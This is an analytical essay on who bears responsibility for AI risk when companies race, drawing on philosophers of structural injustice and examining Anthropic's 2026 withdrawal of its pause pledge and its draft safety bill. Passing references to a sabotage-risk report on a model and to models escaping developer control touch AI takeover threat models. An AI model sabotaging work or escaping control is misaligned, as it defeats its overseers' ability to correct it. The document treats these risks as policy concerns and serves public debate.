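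Companies also try to influence the payoffs. In April 2026, OpenAI published policy proposals that included a public wealth fund and taxes on automated labour. In *El plan de Sam Altman para la era de la superinteligencia* (2026), an Infobae columnist took the proposals seriously but asked why anyone should trust OpenAI to design the rules of a game in which it is the most powerful player. A review in the Harvard Salient, a student magazine, made a similar complaint about Dean Ball's remedies in *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*. According to the review, Ball preferred agreements and incentives for AI companies over direct regulation, and was willing to restrict information about AI to a trusted few. The reviewer thought this would give a handful of companies a monopoly, presumably including OpenAI.

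Companies know things about their technology that legislators don't, so it's reasonable for them to propose rules. Microsoft, for example, asked for regulation of facial recognition, partly because a company that was the only one paying for safeguards might not recover the cost. But a company that helped weaken a rule cannot fairly claim that the weak rule was outside its control. Judging its excuse requires looking at what it asked legislators to do as well as what its competitors did.

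### Does there have to be a race?

All of these models assume that being first is valuable, which Askell and colleagues admitted may not be true. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies suggest these advantages often outweigh those of being first. They described their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases.

An article on Lawfare raised the same doubt about the United States and China. Military technology has historically spread to any country able to build it, and software should spread even faster, so the article concluded that the two countries are in an ongoing competition with no finish line and very small rewards for a temporary lead. If so, they gain less from going fast than many politicians assume, and each will have later chances to reward the other's restraint. Askell and colleagues thought that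 companies could still cut corners in a race without an end, but mainly when they are close together and being ahead is worth something.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also doubt that AI arms races are inevitable. According to the summary in Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the effect of competition on safety varies by industry. In aviation and self-driving cars, the market can reward safety because investigators can usually tell who caused a crash and the law makes clear who is liable. In social media, where harm is harder to trace, the market has not rewarded safety.

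The Tempe crash partly supports the view that competition among self-driving companies can favour the careful ones. Uber lost its permission to test in Arizona, but only after one of its cars had killed a woman, and the car's operator received the heaviest legal penalty. Competition can favour careful companies only if careless ones are penalised for the harm they cause.

Much of the disagreement is about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect advanced AI to spread slowly, partly because people will be cautious about using it. Slow spread would give courts and regulators time to act. The AI Futures Project replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that it could spread much faster. Askell and colleagues had already explained that speed matters because a company that can gain an enormous advantage from one sudden advance has little reason to fear a lawsuit years later. In that case, they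 thought, international oversight or industry self-regulation before a release may work better than penalties afterwards.

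## Can a harm be structural and someone still be to blame?

In John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939), a man on a tractor comes to knock down a tenant farmer's house. When the farmer threatens to shoot him, the driver replies that he will lose his job if he refuses, and that another man would be on the tractor long before the farmer was hanged. His orders come from a bank. The farmer says he will shoot the bank's president and directors, but the driver has heard that the bank takes orders from the East, where somebody told it to make the land profitable or be shut down. When the farmer asks whom he can shoot, the driver says, "Maybe there's nobody to shoot."

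The driver has given the structural reply, since replacing him would not save the house. *Nobody to shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes 2008) takes its title from his answer. Clarissa Hayward, a political scientist, and Steven Lukes, a sociologist, wrote the paper as a dialogue because they disagreed about cases in which some people are clearly dominated but nobody seems responsible. They end with the driver's answer, but in the novel the farmer replies that this isn't like lightning or earthquakes, because men made it and can change it.

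### Who has power when nobody is in control?

Hayward and Lukes agreed that circumstances don't fully determine what people do, and that much of what happens to people isn't planned by anyone. They disagreed about whether rules, laws and social norms can be a source of power over people, or whether only people and organisations can have power.

For Lukes, one reason to talk about power is to work out whom to hold responsible. An actor has power if it could make a difference by acting differently. A city official who could ease a housing shortage but does nothing therefore has power over the people who need homes, even if he has never noticed the problem. But if an actor can't act differently, Lukes calls it powerless, because it only passes on the pressure it is under.

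Hayward thought this left out too much, and used American housing to show why. In the twentieth century, factories left the older cities and middle-class white families moved to the suburbs. City tax revenue fell just as many Black families were arriving from the rural South. Most people would blame a landlord who refuses Black tenants, but few would blame a family for moving to a suburb. Yet together, those moves left many people without decent homes or schools. Governments could have changed this, for instance by limiting suburbs' power to keep their taxes for their own residents. Hayward feared that scholars who look only for powerful culprits would overlook such harms.

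Her example also includes earlier culprits. The Federal Housing Administration, a government agency, insured home loans on terms that favoured all-white neighbourhoods. Less than 2 per cent of the mortgages it insured up to the early 1960s went to African Americans. The policy gave white homeowners a financial interest in keeping their neighbourhoods as they were, which continued after the policy ended. Identifiable officials designed this system, not the people who bought homes decades later.

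Lukes worried that powerful people would escape responsibility by "blaming the system". After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, explained the slow federal response by saying that the Constitution made state and local officials the first to respond. Lukes accepted that officials may have believed their hands were tied, but noted that Warren Evans, a sheriff in Michigan, ignored his governor's plea to wait for a formal request before sending help. The comparison is imperfect, because sending a rescue team raises fewer legal problems than sending combat troops. But we can still test a claim of helplessness by looking for someone under similar constraints who acted differently. Cruise's use of a second operator lets us test Uber's choices in the same way.

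Hayward conceded that too much talk of structural constraint can "pave the way for evasions of moral responsibility". She thought it didn't have to, and that looking only for culprits creates a similar problem. She imagined somebody arguing that unequal suburbs should be left as they are because no bad person had planned them.

By the end of their exchange, Hayward and Lukes agreed that there are at least two kinds of responsibility. Moral responsibility makes an actor liable to blame, while political responsibility is a duty to deal with a problem, like the highway authority's duty to protect the road from avalanches. Their remaining disagreement was largely about the word "power". In the same issue of the journal, Keith Dowding's *Agency and structure* (2008) argued that a description in terms of structures and one in terms of agents can both be true, and that the choice between them reflects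 what the speaker wants to change.

### Young's two models of responsibility

Hayward took the idea of shared political responsibility from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2006) used the example of sweatshop clothing. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought finished clothes from an importer, which dealt with a Philippine exporter, which hired a contractor, which used smaller factories and people sewing at home. The workers often earned less than 6 per cent of the retail price. Small factories could barely stay in business, while the famous brands made large profits and often had no legal responsibility for factory conditions.

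Young called the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model. It traces a past wrong to an actor who caused it voluntarily and with enough knowledge. She kept this model and accepted that people can blame factory owners and managers for what happens in their factories. But blaming them leaves out the retailers, governments and shoppers who keep the system going. She therefore added the social connection model, under which everyone who contributes to an unjust process has a duty to help change it. People can have this forward-looking duty without having done anything wrong, and they can fulfil it only by acting together.

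Young did not think that everyone had to do the same amount, and she proposed four grounds for deciding who must do more:

- Power: a large retailer can change factory conditions more than one shopper can.
- Privilege: people who benefit from the process can usually afford to change their behaviour.
- Interest: people whom the process harms have the strongest reason to change it, and they know most about what is wrong.
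- Collective ability: unions, universities and shareholder groups are already organised, so they can act together more easily.

On the grounds of power and privilege, responsibility for AI risk falls mainly on the leading developers and governments. The ground of interest is easier to abuse. Young meant that victims should help lead a campaign, but a company could use it to tell users to protect themselves, which is the habit Maitra and colleagues criticised.

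Young also recognised that structural language can be misused, which is what worries critics of AI companies. In her last book, she listed excuses people use to avoid responsibility: that outside forces leave them no choice, that their own contribution makes no difference, that they have more immediate duties, or that the problem is somebody else's job. An AI company could make all four by citing its competitors, the futility of slowing down alone, its shareholders and the regulator. Young called the first excuse reification, because it treats the results of human action as if they were natural forces.

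### Can someone be blamed for neglecting the future?

Young died in 2006 and left that book, *Responsibility for Justice*, unfinished. It appeared in 2011 with a foreword by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who raised a problem with Young's separation of duty from blame. Nussbaum argued that if someone ought to help put right a social ill and doesn't, she is guilty of neglecting her duty once the time for action has passed. Suppose a retailer ought to work with others this year to make factories safer. If it does nothing, by next year it will have neglected that duty, and it is strange to say that it only has a new one.

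Young had written that people who fail to act can be criticised but not blamed. Smyth (2021), in *Structural Injustice and the Emotions*, defended her against the charge of inconsistency by comparing her idea of responsibility to the word "tomorrow". "Tomorrow is Sunday" is true on Saturday and false on Sunday, without contradiction. In the same way, responsibility for structural injustice could always concern what an actor should do next, and never what it failed to do before. Robin Zheng defended Young differently, pointing out that Young had said both of her models refer to the past and the future. Smyth replied that Young looked back only to understand how an unjust process works, not to judge the people who took part in it.

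However, Smyth doubted that anyone could live by Young's rule. He argued that people who hear that they should have done more will feel blamed, whatever word the critic uses, and that people who care about a result tend to feel guilt or regret when they fail to achieve it. He cited research finding that nurses who felt guilty about their patients' continued suffering were especially vulnerable to burnout, but admitted that he had found no direct test of his claim.

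Smyth's evidence is about individuals, and his examples are homeowners with a tiny part in a housing shortage. There is good reason not to accuse such people, because they may become defensive and stop listening. A large company has fewer excuses for doing nothing year after year, because it can study its effects, hire people to reduce them and lobby for new rules. Nussbaum's criticism is therefore strongest where an actor has long known about its duty and had the power to fulfil it. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* makes the related argument that Young's model plays down American voters' collective culpability for continuing the Iraq war by re-electing George W. Bush.

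### McKeown's three kinds of structural injustice

Maeve McKeown, a political philosopher from Belfast, agrees with Young that people can have a duty without being to blame. According to The Irish Times (2024), her book *With Power Comes Responsibility* argues that it is a mistake to conflate the two. The newspaper's columnist gave the example of people who decide that the legacy of racism is no concern of theirs because they didn't benefit from slavery, and thought that this way of thinking leads to political apathy. But McKeown also thinks that Young paid too little attention to power. She divides structural injustice into three kinds, according to what powerful actors could have done:

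- Pure: nobody intended or could foresee the injustice, and nobody has the capacity to put it right without changing the whole system.
- Avoidable: powerful actors could foresee the injustice and put it right, but they fail to do so.
- Deliberate: powerful actors could put it right, but they keep it going because they benefit from it.

She thinks the housing shortage is avoidable, partly because some remedies are known to work. In the South Bronx, a programme that gave poor families free legal help between 2005 and 2008 prevented eviction in 86 per cent of cases. She considers sweatshops a deliberate injustice, since clothing companies lobby and write weak codes of conduct to keep labour cheap. She doubts that any injustice is purely structural. Climate change comes closest, because stopping it may require a different economic system, but she thinks governments and companies may still deserve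 blame for what they failed to do.

McKeown's division is more useful for AI than a simple choice between structural harms and culpable ones, because it makes blame depend on foresight and capacity. Deliberate injustice is the hardest kind to apply, because hardly any AI developer wants its products to hurt people. A developer that lobbies against safety rules to cut costs and release earlier accepts the accidents as a side effect, which fits the avoidable kind better. The injustice becomes deliberate when the developer profits from people's weakness itself, for example by keeping test results secret so that customers can't tell a safe product from a dangerous one.

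### A hospital algorithm and a spilled glass of water

In *AI and Structural Injustice*, Himmelreich and Lim applied Young's ideas to AI. Their main example is an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used predicted medical spending as a measure of ill health. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients who are equally ill, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Himmelreich and Lim traced the difference in spending to causes such as doctors' assumptions about Black patients, distance to hospitals and a lack of trust in medicine. An engineer with no prejudice could build this algorithm and still make the injustice worse.

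They also separated blame from the duty to put things right. Someone who spills water on another person's laptop through no fault of his own may still have to pay for the damage. They thought it best to concentrate on this duty, and they rejected the ideas that only the state has it and that nobody does. They added in a footnote that some participants have heavier duties and that some may also be to blame.

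That footnote matters for the hospital algorithm, because someone chose spending as its measure of health. Ziad Obermeyer and his colleagues, who discovered the bias in 2019, found that a version that also predicted health directly reduced it by 84 per cent. The original developer may not have known about the problem, although it could have checked. A developer that made the same choice today, after a widely publicised study, could hardly compare itself to someone who spills water by accident. The injustice would have the same structural causes, but the developer would be more to blame because it should have known better.

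### Explanation, excuse and justification

None of these writers thinks a structural explanation is enough to clear anyone, because explaining an act doesn't by itself excuse it. Every act has an explanation, including the worst ones. Gambling debts may explain why an accountant stole from her employer, but her employer can understand this and still dismiss her.

In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished justifying an act, which means accepting responsibility for it but denying that it was wrong, from excusing it, which means admitting that it was wrong but denying full responsibility. Someone who breaks a neighbour's window to rescue a child from a fire has a justification, and someone who breaks it while sleepwalking has an excuse.

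Competitive pressure explains why a lab hurries, but in the payoff example each lab hurried because it would gain by doing so, and people don't usually accept wanting to gain as an excuse. Pressure begins to excuse an action when it is so severe that nobody could reasonably expect a decent person to resist it. Steinbeck's tractor driver, who has a family to feed during a depression, has a much better excuse than a company that would lose some customers. Even a company facing bankruptcy would struggle to excuse endangering strangers, though it might deserve less blame.

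"If we slow down, a less careful company will win" is different, because the speaker is claiming that hurrying is justified. To support that claim, the company needs evidence that it is more careful than its rival, that the rival would win if it slowed down, and that the company would still be more careful after cutting corners.

The driver's remark that another man would take his place is also closer to a justification than an excuse, because it suggests that his own act does no extra harm. The philosopher Jonathan Glover showed in 1975 why this kind of argument is dangerous when many people act together. He imagined 100 bandits raiding a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit noticeably reduces anyone's meal, but together they leave the villagers with nothing to eat. If making no noticeable difference were a defence,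 no bandit would have done anything wrong.

### A firm halves its safety testing

Suppose a firm plans eight weeks of safety tests for an AI system that advises pharmacists on doses. When a rival announces it will launch a similar product in a month, the chief executive cuts the tests to four weeks. The safety team warns him in writing that the dropped tests cover children's doses. After the launch, the system recommends several wrong doses that those tests would have caught, and some children become seriously ill. The rival also tested for only four weeks, but its product happens to hurt nobody. The regulator has known for two years that companies are cutting their tests. It could require eight weeks, but it hasn't.

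Plaintiffs have accused real AI companies of rushing their tests, but in this hypothetical case the facts are taken as given. The table applies each writer's ideas to the case. These are inferences, because none of the writers discussed it.

| | The firm | The chief executive | The rival | The regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lukes** | To blame, because it could have kept to eight weeks | To blame, because he gave the order and could have refused to | To blame for its own short tests | Responsible through its office and its inaction |
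| **Hayward** | To blame, but also part of a wider pattern | To blame, though a successor would face the same pressure | Adds to the pressure, whether or not it is at fault | Should change the rules for every company |
| **Young** | Liable for the injuries, with a duty to help change the industry | Liable for his decision, with the same duty | Not liable for the injuries, but has a large share of the duty | Has a large share of the duty because of its power |
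| **Nussbaum** | Also to blame if it neglected earlier chances to help change the industry | The same | Becomes blameworthy if it keeps doing nothing | To blame for two years of neglect |
| **McKeown** | To blame for a harm it could foresee and avoid | To blame, because his position gave him real choices | To blame if it could have helped to change the situation | To blame, because it knew and had a remedy |
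| **Himmelreich and Lim** | Must repair the harm, and may also be to blame | Must help to repair it, and may also be to blame | Must help to prevent the next case | Must help to prevent the next case, with a heavier duty |

Nobody in the table lets the firm off. They disagree mostly about the rival and the regulator, which a court looking for the cause of these particular injuries might ignore. Young and McKeown wrote about injustices that keep whole groups poor or powerless. A wrong dose may be a terrible harm without being an injustice of that kind, so their ideas fit this case less closely than they fit sweatshops.

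The chief executive would have a better excuse if he had asked the rival to agree to eight weeks of tests and the regulator to require them, and both had refused. More of the blame would then fall on them. He would still be at fault, because he could have launched but held back the advice on children's doses until the tests were finished.

He might also try to justify the decision. Suppose the system prevents ten serious mistakes a week that pharmacists would otherwise make, and launching without the missing tests causes 15 in total. Waiting four more weeks would have allowed 40 mistakes to prevent 15, so the early launch did less harm overall. This could be a good justification if his figures were sound and he had them when he made the decision. But the same calculation would have favoured skipping the four weeks of tests before the rival announced anything. The rival's launch would affect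 the calculation only if the rival's product were more dangerous and pharmacists would have bought it instead. Otherwise, competition explains why he changed his mind when he did but doesn't help justify the decision.

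## Was competition a reason or an excuse when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge?

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ended what many people had understood as a promise to stop building more powerful AI whenever it could not make that AI safe enough. Its main reason was that pausing alone might leave the world in more danger, because less careful competitors would carry on. Anthropic was using a version of the structural reply to explain its own decision. It published its reasoning, so outsiders can check whether competition justified the change.

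### The old promise and its exception

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, listed abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

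The pledge had an exception in a footnote, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces how it changed. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic's AI could help to prevent it. The second version, from October 2024, also let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

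Many people still took the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic did not correct them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, admitted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of his post, he pointed out that his earlier essays on such commitments had relied on government action and generally discussed escape clauses. A reader replied with a passage about delaying AI "if needed" that did not mention competitors.

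### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For some dangers, the two lists nearly match. Anthropic still commits to protections against people with basic scientific training who want help making chemical or biological weapons. Williams and Freund stressed that the company had not lowered any existing safeguard.

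The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it promises is widest for AI that could do the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that nobody, including the most capable states, could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plans include research into better security, central records of its AI development and tougher testing, but it does not promise to meet the recommended standard alone. The old policy set a high standard that Anthropic could lower if competitors did less. The new policy sets a lower standard, which Anthropic will exceed if it has a clear lead or if its competitors do more.

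The company also added two kinds of publication. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public, nonbinding goals. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one of them in October 2026, ahead of schedule, by building an automated way to look for gaps in its protections against biological weapons. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers. Williams and Freund welcomed both, but pointed out that Anthropic is largely "grading its own homework".

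Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, but none of the revisions restored the general promise to pause. In April, after readers asked for clarification, it added that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, narrowed the circulation of fully unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

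### When Anthropic still promises to wait

Three commitments in an appendix to the policy depend on competitors. In these commitments, a "highly capable" model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that comes with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
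| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for its safety | Delay until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

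The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to. In a close race, Anthropic would lose the most by keeping such a promise, and it also thinks that keeping one might do harm.

Both of Anthropic's commitments to delay require clear or strong evidence about competitors, so the company has no duty to wait if it is unsure how far ahead it is or how careful its rivals are. It could instead have made delay the default and required strong evidence for going ahead.

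The commitment about careful competitors suits a stag hunt, in which each lab would rather be careful if the others were. But if every company made the same commitment and then waited for proof that the others were being careful, none would have to act first. Anthropic's answer is to publish evidence of its own precautions, which would at least give a cautious rival something to respond to.

### Could pausing alone increase the risk?

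Anthropic argues that the public should care about the total risk from all developers. If one developer pauses, the others continue, and those with the weakest protections set the pace. The developer that paused also loses its ability to do safety research and influence others. Pausing alone could therefore make the world more dangerous than carrying on would.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and its competitors add 6, for a total of 8. If the firm pauses, its 2 points disappear and its competitors' contribution changes by x points, so the total becomes 6 + x. The pause reduces risk if x is less than 2 and increases it if x is more than 2.

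- If the competitors take no notice, the total falls to 6.
- If they become a little more dangerous and add 1 point, the total is 7, which is still better than 8.
- If they add 3 points, the total is 9 and the pause has backfired.

Competitors would therefore have to become a third more dangerous to cancel out the benefit of a pause, so it isn't enough to show that they would carry on or even become more dangerous. If the firm added only half a point of risk, a rise of one-twelfth would cancel it out. The argument is stronger for firms whose models add less risk.

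Marginal risk is the risk one developer adds to what would exist without it. Here it is 2 − x, where x is the risk that might reappear elsewhere if the firm stopped. The firm's chief executive might say that the world is safer because his company exists, which would mean x is more than 2. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said something close to this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the founders' hope that the company could reduce overall AI risk compared with a world without it.

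x might be high because customers and researchers could move to less careful companies, and the industry might lose the paused firm's safety research. The length of the pause matters too. In a post announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) cited a report by the research institute RAND that found the highest level of security against theft of AI models is "currently not possible". A promise to wait for that level might mean waiting for years.

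But x could also be negative, because competitors might feel less pressure to hurry, or a pause might alarm governments into acting. Williams and Freund thought a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the danger seriously.

In the race model described earlier, restraint by one team always helps. Each of the five teams causes 16 of the 80 points of risk. If one takes full precautions, its 16 points disappear and the other four teams' combined risk rises by 11, so the total falls to 75. But the model omits much of what worries Anthropic. Its teams start out equally willing to cut corners, and none of them does safety research that helps the rest.

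Evidence is missing on how competitors react. Researchers could compare the leading companies' safeguards and check whether the others shortened their tests, gained customers or hired staff when one company held back. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by delaying the general release of its Mythos models until June 2026. This is evidence that waiting set Anthropic back, but it doesn't show whether other companies became less careful as a result.

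### A danger that had "not yet arisen"

Anthropic admitted in the new policy that the situation it feared, a careful developer pausing while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen", and that sentence was still there in July. But it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for. So Anthropic gave up its promise because it expected that keeping it might become harmful, not because a competitor had forced it to.

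Under the old exception, Anthropic could already have lowered its safeguards if a careless competitor was catching up. Competition alone therefore does not explain why it rewrote the policy instead of waiting to use the exception. Williams and Freund's explanation was that a company using the exception would be tempted to argue that its own contribution to risk was small even when it wasn't. They thought it better for Anthropic to admit that it would not pause than to leave in place a promise it would not keep.

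The new policy reduces that temptation but does not remove it. Anthropic can still justify going ahead by pointing to its marginal risk. If it does so while the industry's total risk is high, it must compare itself with its competitors and report what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the report.

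In its February post, Anthropic gave two reasons besides the difficulty of meeting the highest standards alone: political opinion had turned against regulation, and the company's danger thresholds had proved too vague to convince others. It said the combination had created "a structural challenge". But a company that cannot build a safeguard can still decide not to build the model that needs it. The difficulty explains why keeping the promise would have hurt Anthropic, but only the claim that pausing alone might increase risk could show that keeping it would be wrong.

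The vague thresholds also give critics a reason to suspect the timing. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model the same day, so it was not hiding the problem. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to explain how it had reduced the resulting risks to acceptable levels. The new policy replaced that threshold with a more demanding one, removing an obligation that Anthropic might soon have faced.

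Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected to the lesson other companies would draw from the change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he summed up the new position as a promise not to release potentially unsafe models that lapses "if someone else did it first", and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Other commenters complained that Karnofsky treated the incentives as fixed, and said Anthropic could have campaigned harder to change them.

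Williams and Freund also worried about imitation. They counted 11 other companies that had adopted similar safety frameworks since 2023, and feared that some would use the update as an excuse to weaken theirs. Anthropic takes credit for some of that imitation, which complicates its argument, because competitors that copied its safeguards might copy a pause too. Anthropic could reply that companies more readily copy precautions that demand little of them than ones that demand a lot. That is plausible, but it would mean that Anthropic's example will influence them least when the stakes are highest.

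Karnofsky defended the decision with a structural explanation but, unusually, also named himself as one of the people who made it. He wrote, "I take significant responsibility for this change", and said he had been pushing for it.

### Did Anthropic ask for rules?

Williams and Freund agreed that the collective action problem was real, but proposed a test for any company that cites one. By that test, if Anthropic believes that only strong regulation can solve the problem and that existing regulation is too weak, it should press harder for stronger rules. Karnofsky had written that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely", which Williams and Freund saw as a reason to campaign more. They accepted that the political climate was difficult and that Anthropic had taken some steps, but thought its efforts fell short of what its own reasoning required.

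Anthropic did campaign for such rules, and was sometimes criticised for it. Amodei wrote that the company had played a key role in passing SB 53, a California law that requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and had argued for a stronger version. He also publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to block state AI laws without passing a federal one. In June 2026, Anthropic published proposals to give government the power to stop risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Some opponents thought it was asking for far too much. The investor David Sacks compared the idea to the DMV, the offices where Americans queue for their driving licences (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*).

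In October, however, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster, meaning damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a block, and it would have to ask a federal judge.

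Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress had introduced in July. Under Anthropic's version, the outside evaluators who inspect AI companies would need no licence and could certify themselves. A judge deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm that doing so would cause its developer, users and the public. The bill would also override several state laws and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, thought the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

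The draft would still have bound Anthropic and its main rivals to the same rules. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic's underlying proposals cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading companies had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

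Anthropic also had reason to distrust the government. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Bullock's suggestion that a company might want limits on powers that a hostile president could abuse. This could explain why the draft relied on a judge, but not why evaluators could certify themselves or why state courts would lose power too.

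The October draft is the weakest part of Anthropic's record by Williams and Freund's test. The company had dropped its promise because it could not restrain its competitors alone, and then it proposed a law that would make it hard for anyone to restrain those competitors or Anthropic itself. Brennan and colleagues had found that the industry resisted regulation by invoking a race. Anthropic's conduct is more ambiguous because it was asking for regulation, but a company can also protect itself by asking for a weak rule before somebody else writes a strong one.

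After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise its draft bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company supports overriding state laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard (statement reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

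In his November essay, Amodei asked for much more, including mandatory testing and legal limits on the speed of AI development. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he adds that federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. These proposals fit the collective action argument much better than the draft did. Whether Anthropic passes the test will depend on which bills it supports when Congress is ready to vote.

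### "If we don't, someone worse will"

Anthropic's argument resembles one that the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed in 1973. He imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but needs work. Someone offers him a job in a weapons laboratory. If George refuses, the job will go to a colleague with no such scruples, who will pursue the research more eagerly. If only the results matter, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out George's special responsibility for what he does himself, as opposed to what other people do.

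Even judged by results, the argument works only if George takes the other chemist's place. If the laboratory has enough money to hire both, his reluctance doesn't slow the work, and one more person is making weapons. In AI, new companies have often joined existing ones rather than replacing them. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if people were going to build powerful AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Six years later, former OpenAI employees who wanted to put more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic. Google kept working on AI after OpenAI was founded, as OpenAI did after Anthropic was. Each new company may have improved how the others behave, but it also gave them another competitor.

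The argument can also be correct for every company at once and still lead to a bad result. Suppose three equally careful firms each add 3 points of risk if they all hurry and 1 point if they all slow down. If only one slows down, the other two gain customers and confidence, and each adds 4.5 points. The total is then 10, up from 9 when all three hurry, so each firm can truthfully say that slowing down alone would make the world more dangerous. If all three slowed down, the total would be 3.

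No firm in this example has to be worse than the others. Real companies usually add that they are more careful than their rivals, and they can't all be right about that. With or without that claim, the argument proves only that a firm should not slow down alone, not that hurrying is acceptable. It also gives all three firms a strong reason to support a rule that slows them together. A company that uses the argument to oppose any such rule has either misunderstood it or is trying to mislead its audience.

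In his November essay, Amodei named a different rival, authoritarian states. He called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because those states must not build powerful AI first. This may be a good reason not to stop for years, but it is a weaker reason against a short delay. If American companies are a year ahead of Chinese ones, they could together slow down by several months and still lead. Amodei accepted part of this, asking the industry in the same essay to slow down enough to proceed safely. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic was already holding back the general release of new advanced models, although no law required it to.

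Amodei also promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. By Anthropic's reasoning in February, stopping alone might do no good, because less careful companies would continue. He might reply that such an announcement from a leading company would frighten governments into stopping the others. If so, a pause over a smaller danger might also influence governments, and the old pledge was more useful than Anthropic acknowledged when it dropped it.

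## Could companies or governments have slowed the race in 2026?

Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February because it thought that pausing alone might only help less careful companies. By autumn, the heads of four leading AI companies were saying publicly that the industry should slow down, and two of those companies had already paused some of their own work. Their actions show roughly how far a company can slow down alone and where it needs help from competitors or governments.

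### A resignation and an essay

On 8 September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He had joined from OpenAI earlier that year, partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote in a thread that Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quoted. He accused both of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives".

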